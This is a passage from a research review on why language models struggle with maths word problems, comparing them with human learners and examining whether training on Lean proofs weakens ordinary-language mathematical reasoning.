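| 13–14 | Addition, but not yet 5 and 3 | 18 becomes more likely (11 + 7) |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | 18 becomes less likely and 8 more likely |
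| 18 | Everything needed for 5 + 3 | 8 is almost certain |

The answer 18 appears in neither story. The model can produce it only by combining the operation from one story with the numbers from the other, so at layers 13 and 14 it must represent the operation independently of particular numbers.

The operation also carries over from letters to numbers. The researchers took hidden states from a story whose answer is x − y and inserted them into a story whose answer is 5 + 3. The answer 2, which is 5 − 3, became more likely from layer 13 and overtook 8 by layer 15. This worked almost as well when the two stories had unrelated settings. Multiplication and division also carried over into addition problems. This is fairly good evidence that these models represent at least the basic operations separately from a story's surface details, which a model that only remembered particular problems wouldn't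 do.

The same order appeared in two Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the operation appeared around layers 18 to 20 and calculation began at about layer 22. In Qwen2.5-14B, the operation appeared around layers 29 to 32 and calculation began at layer 36.

These findings cover only very easy problems, with one or two operations and whole numbers up to 50. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the two-operation problems, so the researchers report two-operation results only for the Qwen models. The method also covers only a single immediate answer. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words before it answers can formulate, calculate and go back to the story many times, so a fixed order of layers may not describe that process.

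Choosing between addition and subtraction is also only a small part of formulation. In many of the stories, a single verb such as "buys" or "gives away" reveals the operation, and patching can't show whether the model represents the situation or just responds to the verb. The experiment explains how models succeed on such problems, but it provides no direct evidence about which step fails in a contest story with several conditions that depend on one another.

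### Whether sentence structure causes failures

Before a model can choose an operation, it must work out how the words in a sentence relate. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, argue that unfamiliar sentence structure causes many errors on problems that models could otherwise solve. They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on GSM8K and three other sets of school problems.

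They scored each problem with a measure based on Dependency Locality Theory, which links the difficulty of a sentence to the distance between words that belong together. The measure has three parts. D counts the nouns, names, numbers and verbs. I counts how many of these stand between each word and the word it depends on. S counts the grammatical expectations that are open at a given point, such as a subject still waiting for its verb. The score for a problem is:

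(total I / total D) + (highest S / number of words) + total D

On GSM8K, the problems that models got wrong had average scores of 25.4 to 29.0, compared with 22.2 to 23.9 for those they got right. The difference was statistically significant for all five models on GSM8K, but for only one on MultiArith, which has simpler and more uniform wording.

The last term of the score is a count of content words, although Williamson and colleagues describe the score as independent of length. In their example, "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", D is 5 and I is 1, so the first term is 0.2 and the last is 5. The score therefore mostly measures length. Longer GSM8K problems also tend to need more steps, which would make them harder in any grammatical form. The association with errors is real, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of sentence structure.

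Their second experiment changed the wording directly. For each problem a model got wrong, they found a grammatically similar one that it had got right. Llama-3 8B then rewrote the failed problem to follow the structure of the solved one, and the original model tried again. On GSM8K, accuracy appeared to rise by between 4.3 points for Qwen and 11.7 points for Granite.

However, the models retried only the problems they had failed, so their accuracy couldn't fall. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in any wording. It fails half of them at first, then solves half of those when they are reworded. Its accuracy seems to rise from 50% to 75%, although the new wording is no easier than the old. Even if the rewording caused all of the improvement, it corrected only between 13% and 32% of each model's errors on GSM8K, so most of the errors have some other cause.

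The rewrites also change more than grammar. In one problem, Linus "buys a mobile device for $20", and the solver has to assume that the other devices cost the same. The rewritten version gives the price as "$20 each", which does part of the formulation for the model. Another rewrite removes the sentences about a birthday and a ticket booth from a problem about a trip to the circus, leaving the model fewer irrelevant details.

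One person checked ten pairs and found that all the rewrites kept the original meaning. But one rewrite dropped the word "full" from a story about three full boxes of pencils. The solver needs that word to know that each box can hold only eight pencils, and so to work out how many boxes the two sisters need. The model had also solved all ten problems after the rewriting, so the check doesn't show how good the other rewrites were.

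A fair test would rewrite problems the models had solved as well as those they had failed, and count both new errors and new correct answers. It would also include rewrites that change the wording without simplifying the grammar. Williamson and colleagues outline part of such a test in their appendix, which would rewrite the most complex quarter of all problems whether or not the model had solved them, but they didn't have time to run it.

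## Do people also find word problems harder than equations?

The small models that Calais and colleagues tested did better on equations than on the same problems told as stories. In people, the direction of the gap depends on age and the type of problem, so the human results don't show that stories are harder in themselves. Young children often fail a story problem whose arithmetic they can do, while teenagers starting algebra do better on simple stories than on equations. In the human studies that compare stories with equations, "formal" means bare symbols.

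### How children get from a story to a sum

The psychologists Kintsch and Greeno published an influential theory of word problems in 1985. In it, the reader builds a situation model, a mental picture of the people and things in the story and what happens to them, and works out the mathematics from it. According to *The nature of quantities influences the representation of arithmetic problems* (2023), the reader does this by choosing a schema, a stored pattern for a type of problem such as a comparison, and filling in the numbers.

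Young children can fail at this stage even when the arithmetic is trivial. *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) describes an experiment in which Cummins and colleagues gave first-graders the same problems as stories and as plain arithmetic. All the children solved 6 − 2, but only 27% gave the right answer when told that Mary had 6 marbles and John had 2, and asked how many John had "less than Mary".

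Small changes in wording can remove most of the difficulty. Hudson told nursery-school children about five birds and three worms. Only 17% answered correctly when he asked how many more birds than worms there were, but 83% did when he asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm. A child can answer the second question by giving each bird a worm and counting the birds left over, without knowing that the problem calls for subtraction. Critics of the schema theory use this result to argue that the theory underestimates how much a child's interpretation of the story matters.

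Children can also skip the situation model and go straight from the numbers to a calculation. In the original study, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated an age for the captain with 26 sheep and 10 goats. Strohmaier and colleagues explain that these children may know the answer is absurd, but have learned that they are expected to answer problems in mathematics lessons with a number. Researchers call this behaviour "suspension of sense-making". DeepSeek-R1's training may have given it a similar habit.

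### Why algebra beginners do better on stories

In an earlier survey by Koedinger and Nathan, most of the 67 high school mathematics teachers expected algebra students to find story problems harder than equations. To test this belief, Koedinger and Nathan gave eight problems each to two groups of high school students, nearly all in or just past their first algebra course. The students had 18 minutes and no calculators. Besides story problems and equations, the test included "word equations", which describe the calculation in words but without a story.

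| Form | Example | Correct, 76 students (%) | Correct, 171 students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Ted multiplied his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, added $66 in tips and found he had earned $81.90. What is his hourly wage? | 66 | 70 |
| Word equation | Multiply some number by 6, add 66, and get 81.9. What is the number? | 62 | 61 |
| Equation | x × 6 + 66 = 81.90 | 43 | 42 |

Results on the word equations show that most of the advantage came from the language, not from the story about the waiter and his tips. The story helped mainly when the numbers were decimals. With decimals, students in the larger group solved 68% of the story problems and 48% of the word equations. The stories were easier partly because thinking of dollars and cents kept students from misaligning the decimal points.

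Many students couldn't read the equations. They left 26% of the equations blank, compared with 8% of the problems in words. The stories also led them to a more reliable method. On half of the stories like Ted's, where the unknown comes at the start, students worked backwards without writing an equation. For Ted's, that meant subtracting 66 from 81.90 to get 15.90, then dividing by 6 to get 2.65. Working backwards gave the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 51% for manipulating symbols, although students may have saved the symbols for harder problems.

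One objection is that Ted's story names each operation, so it leaves the student little to formulate. *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations* (Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan, 2008) later compared such stories with more natural ones, in which a mother "kept" $64 of her lottery winnings instead of someone "subtracting" it. College students solved 77% of the stories that named the operations and 79% of the natural ones, so the artificial wording doesn't explain the result. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, lists one replication of the 2004 study, from 2011, which also found an advantage for text.

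### When equations become easier

The later experiment also showed where the advantage ends. Its 153 college algebra students received some problems in which the unknown appears once and others in which it appears twice.

| Equation | Subject of the story | Story correct (%) | Equation correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x + 0.12 = 2.57 | Price of a donut | 80 | 79 |
| 6x + 46 = 65.50 | A waiter's wage | 71 | 80 |
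| (x − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50 | Lottery winnings | 83 | 23 |
| x + (x + 6) = 38 | Boys and girls in a class | 54 | 71 |
| x − 0.15x = 38.24 | Jeans at a 15% discount | 4 | 29 |
| 5.7x − 22 = 5.4x | Two currency exchanges | 5 | 41 |

Working backwards fails when the unknown appears twice. If a pair of jeans costs $38.24 after a 15% discount, the discount is 15% of the original price, which is the number the solver is trying to find. Adding 15% to $38.24 gives $43.98, but the correct answer is $44.99. Students who used algebra on story problems of this type were right 37% of the time, compared with 7% for those who used informal methods. An equation helps greatly here, but students who are given a story have to write the equation first.

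In this group, the advantage of stories on the simpler problems depends entirely on the lottery equation, whose brackets and division sign confused the students. They did about equally well in both forms on the other two simple problems. However, 65 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who were much better at mathematics, showed the same overall pattern on a partly different set of problems. They did 6 points better on stories when the unknown appeared once, and 6 to 12 points better on equations when it appeared twice.

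Contest problems are far more complicated than the jeans problem, so people would probably lose accuracy on the ContextMATH stories too. Scores from strong human contestants would show whether the models' 13-point loss is large by human standards.

### Recognising a known method in a new story

People often fail to notice that a problem is like one they have already solved. The entry *Analogy* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes early findings that people tend to recall earlier cases by their surface features, though later researchers disputed this. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, showed that whether people notice the likeness depends on how they learned the method.

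They used two school topics with the same structure. In algebra, a mechanic cuts nine rods whose lengths rise in equal steps from 6 feet to 10, and the question is how much metal he needs. In physics, a jet accelerates steadily for eight seconds, covering 25 metres in the first second and 375 in the last, and the question is how far it travels. The same formula solves both:

total = number of terms × (first + last) / 2

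The formula gives 9 × (6 + 10) / 2 = 72 feet for the rods and 8 × (25 + 375) / 2 = 1,600 metres for the jet.

Six able ninth-graders studied the algebra chapter and six studied the physics chapter. The next day, each student received three problems from the other subject, without being told that the two were related. The algebra students used their new method on 13 of 18 physics problems (72%). The physics students used theirs on 2 of 18 algebra problems, both solved by one student who gradually worked out that the first measurement was "like the beginning speed".

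Bassok and Holyoak argue that students learn when a method applies along with the method itself. Algebra lessons use letters that aren't tied to any subject, and years of word problems have taught students that the setting rarely matters. Physics lessons teach them to look for a moving body, a speed and an acceleration before they use the formula, so students who learn it there have no reason to try it on a problem about metal rods.

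Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, college students learned the algebra only from examples about moving bodies, and they used the method on 85% of problems about money or people, so learning from motion problems doesn't in itself prevent transfer. In the other, students who had learned the algebra used it on 59% of the physics problems, but on only 35% if they had first read about the concepts of motion. The groups in all three experiments were small, though an earlier classroom study by the same researchers found an equally lopsided result.

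Both groups of ninth-graders got 94% of the unfamiliar problems right, but the physics students used slower methods, such as adding the rods one at a time. Most tests of language models mark only the answers, which would have hidden this difference.

The algebra students' success is also weaker evidence for purely abstract teaching than it may seem, because their chapter included word problems and they had already solved many others at school.

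### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

A much larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), found that arithmetic can fail to carry over from market to classroom and from classroom to market. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

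In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual amounts from 201 of the working children. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the total, 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, and give 163 in change. Between 95% and 98% got each sale right within two tries, mostly in their heads. Yet only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Only 3% could do similar divisions when the researchers read them aloud, so the written format wasn't the main obstacle.

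Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test in Delhi with 400 working children and compared them with 200 schoolchildren of the same age.

| Task | Working children correct (%) | Schoolchildren correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15 | 56 |
| Imaginary sales, described in words | 76 | 96 |
| Sales in a market (a pretend one for the schoolchildren) | 96 to 99 | 51 to 69 |

Even with paper and unlimited time, the schoolchildren made many mistakes in the pretend market. In another comparison, only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children could solve.

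The imaginary sales complicate the claim in the paper's title. The schoolchildren solved almost all of these word problems, so what they had learned at school did carry over to stories, though much less well to running a stall. The working children's skills also carried over in part, since they solved 61% of the imaginary sales with two goods and an unfamiliar way of pricing. Skills seem to carry over to somewhat different tasks, but less well as the tasks become less familiar.

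The working children also apparently abandoned a reliable method as the problems came to look more like school exercises. Only 4% used pen and paper for an imaginary sale of something they sold themselves, but 58% did for sums without any setting. Payment for correct answers made no difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The two groups differed in more than their work, including about a year of schooling in the schoolchildren's favor, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of market experience alone.

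### Which mistakes models share with children

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal, Stolfo et al., 2024) tested language models for three weaknesses that earlier research had found in children. First, children can be misled by words that suggest the wrong operation. If Ana has 8 apples, 3 more than Ben, the word "more" suggests addition, but finding how many Ben has takes subtraction. Second, children find comparisons harder than stories in which someone gives something away, even when the arithmetic is the same. Third, they make more mistakes in sums that require carrying a digit.

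The models shared children's first two weaknesses, which Opedal and colleagues link to understanding the text and planning the solution, the steps that make up formulation. They did not share the third, which Opedal and colleagues link to calculation.

These models included Llama 2 and Mistral, both from 2023. Such effects would rarely show up as wrong answers in newer models, because the most recent ones that Strohmaier and colleagues tested solved standard school problems almost perfectly. A new test would need harder problems or another measure, such as how long a model reasons before it answers.

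Children and language models may make the same mistake for different reasons. A first-grader may misunderstand "less than" because she is still learning what the phrase means. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read, and may make the mistake because "more" usually accompanies addition in that text. Older children may use the same cue as a shortcut, which would be a closer parallel, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone.

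The difference in experience matters even more when comparing stories with equations. Koedinger and Nathan argue that their students struggled with equations because they had used English all their lives and algebra for only about a year. They expected the gap to shrink or even reverse in countries such as Russia and Singapore, where children start using letters for unknowns much earlier. Models learn from very large amounts of words and symbols together, and Strohmaier and colleagues point out that a model processes both as the same kind of token. Koedinger and Nathan's argument is therefore no reason to expect models to struggle with equations as beginners do.

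Human results are a poor guide to how much worse a model should do on word problems than on equations, but they do show that a wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of mathematical ability. The children in the Kolkata market could multiply, add and subtract, and many of them still failed at school arithmetic. Similarly, a model that fails a word problem may have the mathematics it needs and not use it.

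The word equations would also be useful for testing models, because they state a problem in words without a setting. If a model does worse on a word equation than on the same problem in symbols, the setting can't be the reason. The setting is probably the reason if the model loses accuracy only when the problem is about Ted and his tips.

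## Do models trained to write machine-checked proofs get worse at ordinary-language problems?

Some provers get worse, but by very different amounts. One prover scored about 5 percentage points lower on ordinary-language mathematics than the model it came from. In another study, of two provers built from the same model, one may have improved slightly while the other lost most of its ability to give correct answers in words. These studies trained models to write code for a proof checker, and their ordinary-language tests consisted mostly of abstract problems. No study has yet compared a prover with its starting model on matched abstract and word problems.

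### A prover and the model it came from

Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*. They tested Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, a prover with 7 billion parameters, against Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the mathematics model it was built from. Kimina normally writes Lean, but they prompted it to write solutions in ordinary language so that they could mark both models in the same way.

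| Test | Qwen2.5-Math (%) | Kimina (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 83.6 | 78.7 | −4.9 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 16.7 | 11.0 | −5.7 |
| AIME 2024, pass@4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | −9.2 |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 43.3 | 32.0 | −11.3 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 46.7 | 40.9 | −5.8 |

The MATH result is the more reliable of the two. A loss of 4.9 points would be about twice the standard error on the 500-problem subset and far too large to be chance on the full test of 5,000 problems.

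The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 5.7-point loss amounts to fewer than two problems. Qwen's four AIME scores correspond to 5, 10, 13 and 14 solved problems, but Kimina's don't correspond to whole numbers. Kimina's scores are therefore probably averages over many attempts, while Qwen's may come from a single set of attempts. A model that solves 11% of the problems on average would get five or more right in perhaps one run in five. Kimina also scores lower at pass@4, pass@8 and pass@16, but these losses add little evidence if they come from the same attempts.

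Some of the loss may also be unrelated to mathematical ability. If Kimina reverted to Lean on a few percent of the problems, or gave answers in a format not accepted in marking, those answers would count as wrong.

The result provides very little evidence about word problems, because MATH includes some but there is no separate score for them. Kimina could well lose more on word problems than on abstract ones, because provers get no practice in formulation. Researchers could test this by giving both models the ContextMATH problems in their original and story forms.

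### Whether the reward for compiled proofs is the cause

Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning weakens a prover's ability to reason. They say a prover rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof learns to split a goal into trivial pieces that Lean's automatic tactics can finish, because the reward doesn't favour an insightful argument over brute force.

In one example from Liang and colleagues, the task is to prove that if the product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is eight times their sum, their squares add up to 77. A person might call the middle number n, which gives (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) = 24n, so n² = 25 and the numbers are 4, 5 and 6. Kimina instead proved that the first number is at most 6 and had Lean check the cases. Checking every case up to a proven limit is a valid method and suits Lean, though Liang and colleagues describe it as a lucky guess.

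Their stronger example comes from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It asks for every function f on the integers for which f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)), whatever a and b are. A good solution takes three short steps:

1. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + f(0).
2. Setting b = 0 and using the first result gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0).
3. Putting both results into the original equation gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0).

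The third equation means that f is a straight line, and the first then leaves only f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + c. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, proposed essentially this route. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover with 671 billion parameters, found no such structure in three attempts in Lean. In one attempt, it substituted about 25 pairs of values into the equation and used Lean to simplify all the results together.

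These attempts show that a strong prover can rely on brute force when a problem needs an idea. They don't show that reinforcement learning caused this, because there are only three attempts, all at one problem, and none by the same model before that training. A model that has learned to write brute-force proofs in Lean may still argue well in words.

Kimina's training is a bigger problem for the explanation. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), its developers used reinforcement learning on a 72-billion-parameter prover, then distilled it into the 7-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues tested. In distillation, a small model usually learns to imitate a larger model's output. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning to the small Kimina model, says that a rival prover had distillation followed by reinforcement learning. It doesn't say this about Kimina, which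 suggests that the small model was trained only by imitation.

If so, reinforcement learning can't have damaged the small model directly. The small model could still have learned faults from the large one, which would make the explanation partly right. Even the large model's reward didn't depend only on whether a proof compiled, since *Prover Agent* mentions a penalty for inconsistency.

A fair test would compare how the 72-billion-parameter model does on ordinary-language problems before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could also compare the Leanabell version of the small model with the Kimina model it came from. If reinforcement learning on proofs harms ordinary reasoning, the Leanabell version should do worse.

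The comparison also doesn't control for the effect of further training in general. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had already been trained on problems like those in MATH, and almost any later training on something else might have lowered its scores. Two more copies of the model would help, one trained for equally long on ordinary-language solutions and the other on, say, ordinary computer code. If the copy trained on code also lost 5 points, the drop would not be specific to training on proofs.

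### Two provers from the same starting model

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) compare performance across several stages of training. Their benchmark has 321 university-level problems in 13 areas of mathematics, and most come in more than one form. One problem concerns a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step until it reaches either of two limits. In the Lean version, the model has to prove a formula for the expected number of steps. In the direct-answer version, it is asked for the formula in ordinary mathematical language. In a multiple-choice version, it has to pick which of five results would help most, and the right choice is the optional stopping theorem.

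| Model | Lean proofs (%) | Direct answers (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1.3 | 25.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after SFT | 9.1 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after RL | 11.3 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6 | 4.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |

DeepSeek's prover gave more correct direct answers after each stage of training on proofs, including reinforcement learning, the stage that Liang and colleagues blame for the opposite result in Kimina. But the gain may be chance. Judging by the percentages, the set had 81 direct-answer problems, so the prover went from 21 correct answers to 30, or 37.0%. Yuan and colleagues also list the final version combined with a search method for Lean proofs, and there it scored 42.0%. That method shouldn't affect answers in words, so differences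 of about 5 points probably mean little.

Goedel-Prover-SFT's low score is much harder to attribute to chance. *Prover Agent* describes the model as a fine-tuned version of the same DeepSeek base model. The base model answered 21 of the 81 problems correctly, while Goedel-Prover-SFT answered only 4. Even if the base model had missed all 4 of those, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.001.

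Both provers had supervised fine-tuning on proofs and became about equally good at Lean, but their direct-answer scores ended up 27 points apart. The effect of proof training on ordinary-language mathematics must therefore depend heavily on the details of the training, perhaps including how much reasoning in words accompanied the proofs.

Goedel-Prover-SFT may have become worse at mathematics, or it may have answered many of the questions with Lean code. Either would explain its multiple-choice score, which is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

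The drop in DeepSeek's multiple-choice score is also hard to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 53.1%, higher than the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 at 51.7%. The base model is unlikely to contain more knowledge of advanced mathematics than R1, so the scores must partly reflect how well a model handles the multiple-choice format. The safest conclusion is that training on proofs made these models worse at answering multiple-choice questions, whether or not it changed their mathematical knowledge.

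### Definitions in applied mathematics

A prover could stay good at answering questions but lose the ability to set up a problem. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with AMBER, a benchmark of 200 applied mathematics problems. In 82 of them, a model has to write a definition in Lean and then prove that it is correct.

Suppose the task is to find the point in a solid ball closest to the ball's centre, which is the centre itself. If the Lean statement only says that a closest point exists, a model can prove it with a general theorem about closed and bounded sets, without naming the point. AMBER therefore has a separate slot for the answer. In a harder kind of problem, the model has to rewrite one optimisation problem as another. For example, to minimise the largest absolute value in a table of numbers, it can add a variable t, require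 every entry to lie between −t and t, and minimise t.

Of the tests given to provers, this one comes closest to testing formulation, but the model still starts from a Lean file that states the original problem precisely, not from a story.

Yang and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts per problem. The table shows how many problems it solved.

| | Optimisation | Convex analysis | Numerical algebra | Probability | Total |
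|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problems (those needing a definition)** | 50 (32) | 50 (14) | 50 (31) | 50 (5) | 200 (82) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Goedel-Prover 32B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Kimina-Prover 72B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The three general-purpose models solved more problems than the two provers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to "tactical overfitting", in which fine-tuning on proofs teaches a model to treat every task as something to prove. In their examples, Kimina used a proof command where it didn't belong and wrote a plausible but wrong definition for a related optimisation problem.

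These examples show real mistakes, but the scores don't support the explanation. The gap between 12 problems and 8 could easily be chance, since a sign test can't give a p-value below 0.125 for a net difference of four. Most of the gap also comes from convex analysis, where 36 of the 50 problems are ordinary theorems with nothing to define. The provers did about as well as the general models in optimisation and numerical algebra, where most problems need a definition. The provers solved 5 and 6 of these problems, and the general models solved 5 to 7.

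The general models may simply be a little better at Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models, or close versions of them, on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis that required no definitions. With 32 attempts at each of the 100 undergraduate theorems, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking proved 7, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 6 and Kimina-Prover-72B proved 4. These differences are small too, but they suggest that DeepSeek's lead on AMBER is not specific to definitions. Neither study tested the models that the two provers started from, so neither can show what the provers lost in training.

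### Hints, rewording and unfamiliar names

Training on proofs can also make a model depend on a familiar problem format. Yuan and colleagues turned the correct multiple-choice answers into hints and added them to the Lean problems. For the random walk, the hint would point to the optional stopping theorem. The hints helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but clearly lowered the scores of two Goedel provers. A correct hint can't make the mathematics harder, so the unfamiliar text in the prompt must have disrupted the provers.

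Liang and colleagues found something similar when the help was written in Lean. When they gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a theorem along with lemmas, smaller results it could use without proving them again, it tended to ignore the lemmas and start from scratch. They suspect that its training contained few problems of this kind. A narrow range of training problems is a simpler explanation than a general loss of reasoning.

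Rewording the problems gave a less certain result. Experts rewrote 30 MathAdv problems so that they looked different but relied on the same ideas, and Yuan and colleagues tested 14 systems on both versions. Six systems solved four problems only in the original form and two only in the new form, a difference that could easily be luck. Goedel-Prover-V2 showed the clearest difference, solving six only in the original form and none only in the new one. On its own, that result would have a p-value of 0.03, but one such result among 14 systems isn't surprising.

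The new versions may also be harder to prove in Lean. In one original problem, the model has to show that a set of weighted averages of three points is a triangle. The new version replaces the weighted averages with "the smallest convex set" containing the points. A mathematician knows that these are the same set, but a Lean proof has to establish this or cite the right library theorem.

Names are another surface feature of formal problems. Lean's mathematical library uses the name `add_comm` for the theorem that a + b = b + a, and a model can infer from the name alone what the theorem is for. A prover could choose theorems by name without following the logic. Yang and colleagues found signs of this when they classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1's attempts at AMBER. Almost half were about theorems or definitions that don't exist. One of the nonexistent names, `convexHull_eq_sInter`,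 looks just like a real library name.

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) addresses this question with an obfuscated version of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean by having them build up arithmetic from basic rules. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) counts 74 different statements in the game and notes that it uses its own definition of the natural numbers. This makes the game a good test because a prover can't rely as much on results memorised from the standard library. The 2026 study was motivated partly by earlier evidence that language models write worse code when the variables have unfamiliar names.

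Replacing the lemma name `add_comm` with a meaningless one throughout leaves the logic unchanged, and Lean accepts the same proofs once they use the new name. If a prover then does worse, the loss of meaningful names must be responsible, but that wouldn't prove that the prover can't reason. Meaningful names save people work too, and without them a prover has to read every available statement to find the one it needs. Testing people who know Lean on the same renamed problems would show how large a drop is reasonable.

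### Correct proofs in words, almost none in Lean

Most general-purpose models, by contrast, can solve difficult mathematics in words but often can't write the solution in Lean. Pu and colleagues measured both skills in the same models on the same theorems, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying examinations. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the undergraduate result and then the doctoral one, both out of 100.

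| Model | Correct proofs in words, one attempt | Theorems proved in Lean, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 and 75 | 1 and 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 and 66 | 7 and 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 and 42 | 1 and 0 |

GPT-5.5 graded the proofs written in ordinary language, and a language model may accept a proof with a subtle gap that Lean would reject. But even if half of the proofs it accepted from GLM-5.1 were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have proved 45 undergraduate theorems in ordinary language, compared with one in Lean.

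The Lean attempts failed mainly because the models cited library theorems that don't exist or left parts of the proof unfinished. Some errors came from distinctions that hardly matter on paper. For example, models often confused Lean's type for ordinary real numbers with its type for the non-negative numbers, including infinity, that measure the size of a set.

GLM-5.1 did better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking in ordinary language but worse in Lean, so skill in one doesn't determine skill in the other. Training on Lean proofs seems to make a large difference to performance in Lean. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, but it was trained on many Lean proofs. It proved four of the undergraduate theorems in Lean, while GLM-5.1 proved one.

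Pu and colleagues didn't test any specialised prover in ordinary language, so their results can't show whether training in Lean makes models worse at it. They do show that a model's Lean score can badly underestimate its mathematical ability. Similarly, the low ordinary-language scores of provers such as Goedel-Prover-SFT may underestimate their mathematical ability.

Liang and colleagues cite an even better-known gap on problems from PutnamBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate in ordinary language was over 80%, based on human checks of its proofs, while the best prover, the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved less than 8% in Lean. Because these are different models, the gap may reflect a difference in mathematical ability as well as the difficulty of Lean.

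The 8% figure dates from mid-2025 and shouldn't be taken as the current limit. Pu and colleagues note that a newer system, Seed-Prover, has proved every problem in miniF2F. But on their own benchmark, GPT-5.5 proved only 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts. Formal proving is now reliable on familiar contest problems but not yet in areas such as analysis, which older benchmarks cover less well.

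### Giving the reasoning and the proving to different models

If one model reasons well in words and another writes Lean well, they can share the work. Liang and colleagues built a system of this kind for IMO problems:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the theorem in Lean, plans a proof, and writes a list of lemmas as Lean statements without proofs.
2. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 makes up to 128 attempts to prove each lemma. The system discards any lemma that it can't prove.
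3. A general-purpose model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o3, proves the original theorem with the help of the remaining lemmas.

The researchers had planned to use the prover for the last step too, but changed the plan when it ignored the lemmas. The system solved five IMO problems from 2000 to 2024. To their knowledge, no openly available prover had before then solved any of the non-geometry problems from those years.

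Liang and colleagues see this as support for their claim that specialised training damages reasoning. But the system also adds a much stronger model and many more attempts, which would probably have helped even if the prover's reasoning had been intact. Their analysis of the failures also shows that on many unsolved problems, Gemini produced a plausible plan but the prover couldn't prove the lemmas. When the team supplied the missing proofs by hand, or set Lean to accept the lemmas without proof, the system solved considerably more problems, so the main limit at that point was the prover's ability to prove things in Lean.

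This division of labour makes sense only if the specialised prover is better at Lean than the general model, and in 2026 that is often no longer true. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) split textbook solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises into single steps and stated each step in Lean. The model receives everything the solution has established so far and must prove only the next step. For a sample of 280 exercises, the team tested both one step and the whole exercise, with eight attempts at each.

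| Model | Single steps (%) | Whole exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6 | 5.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 35.7 | 4.3 |

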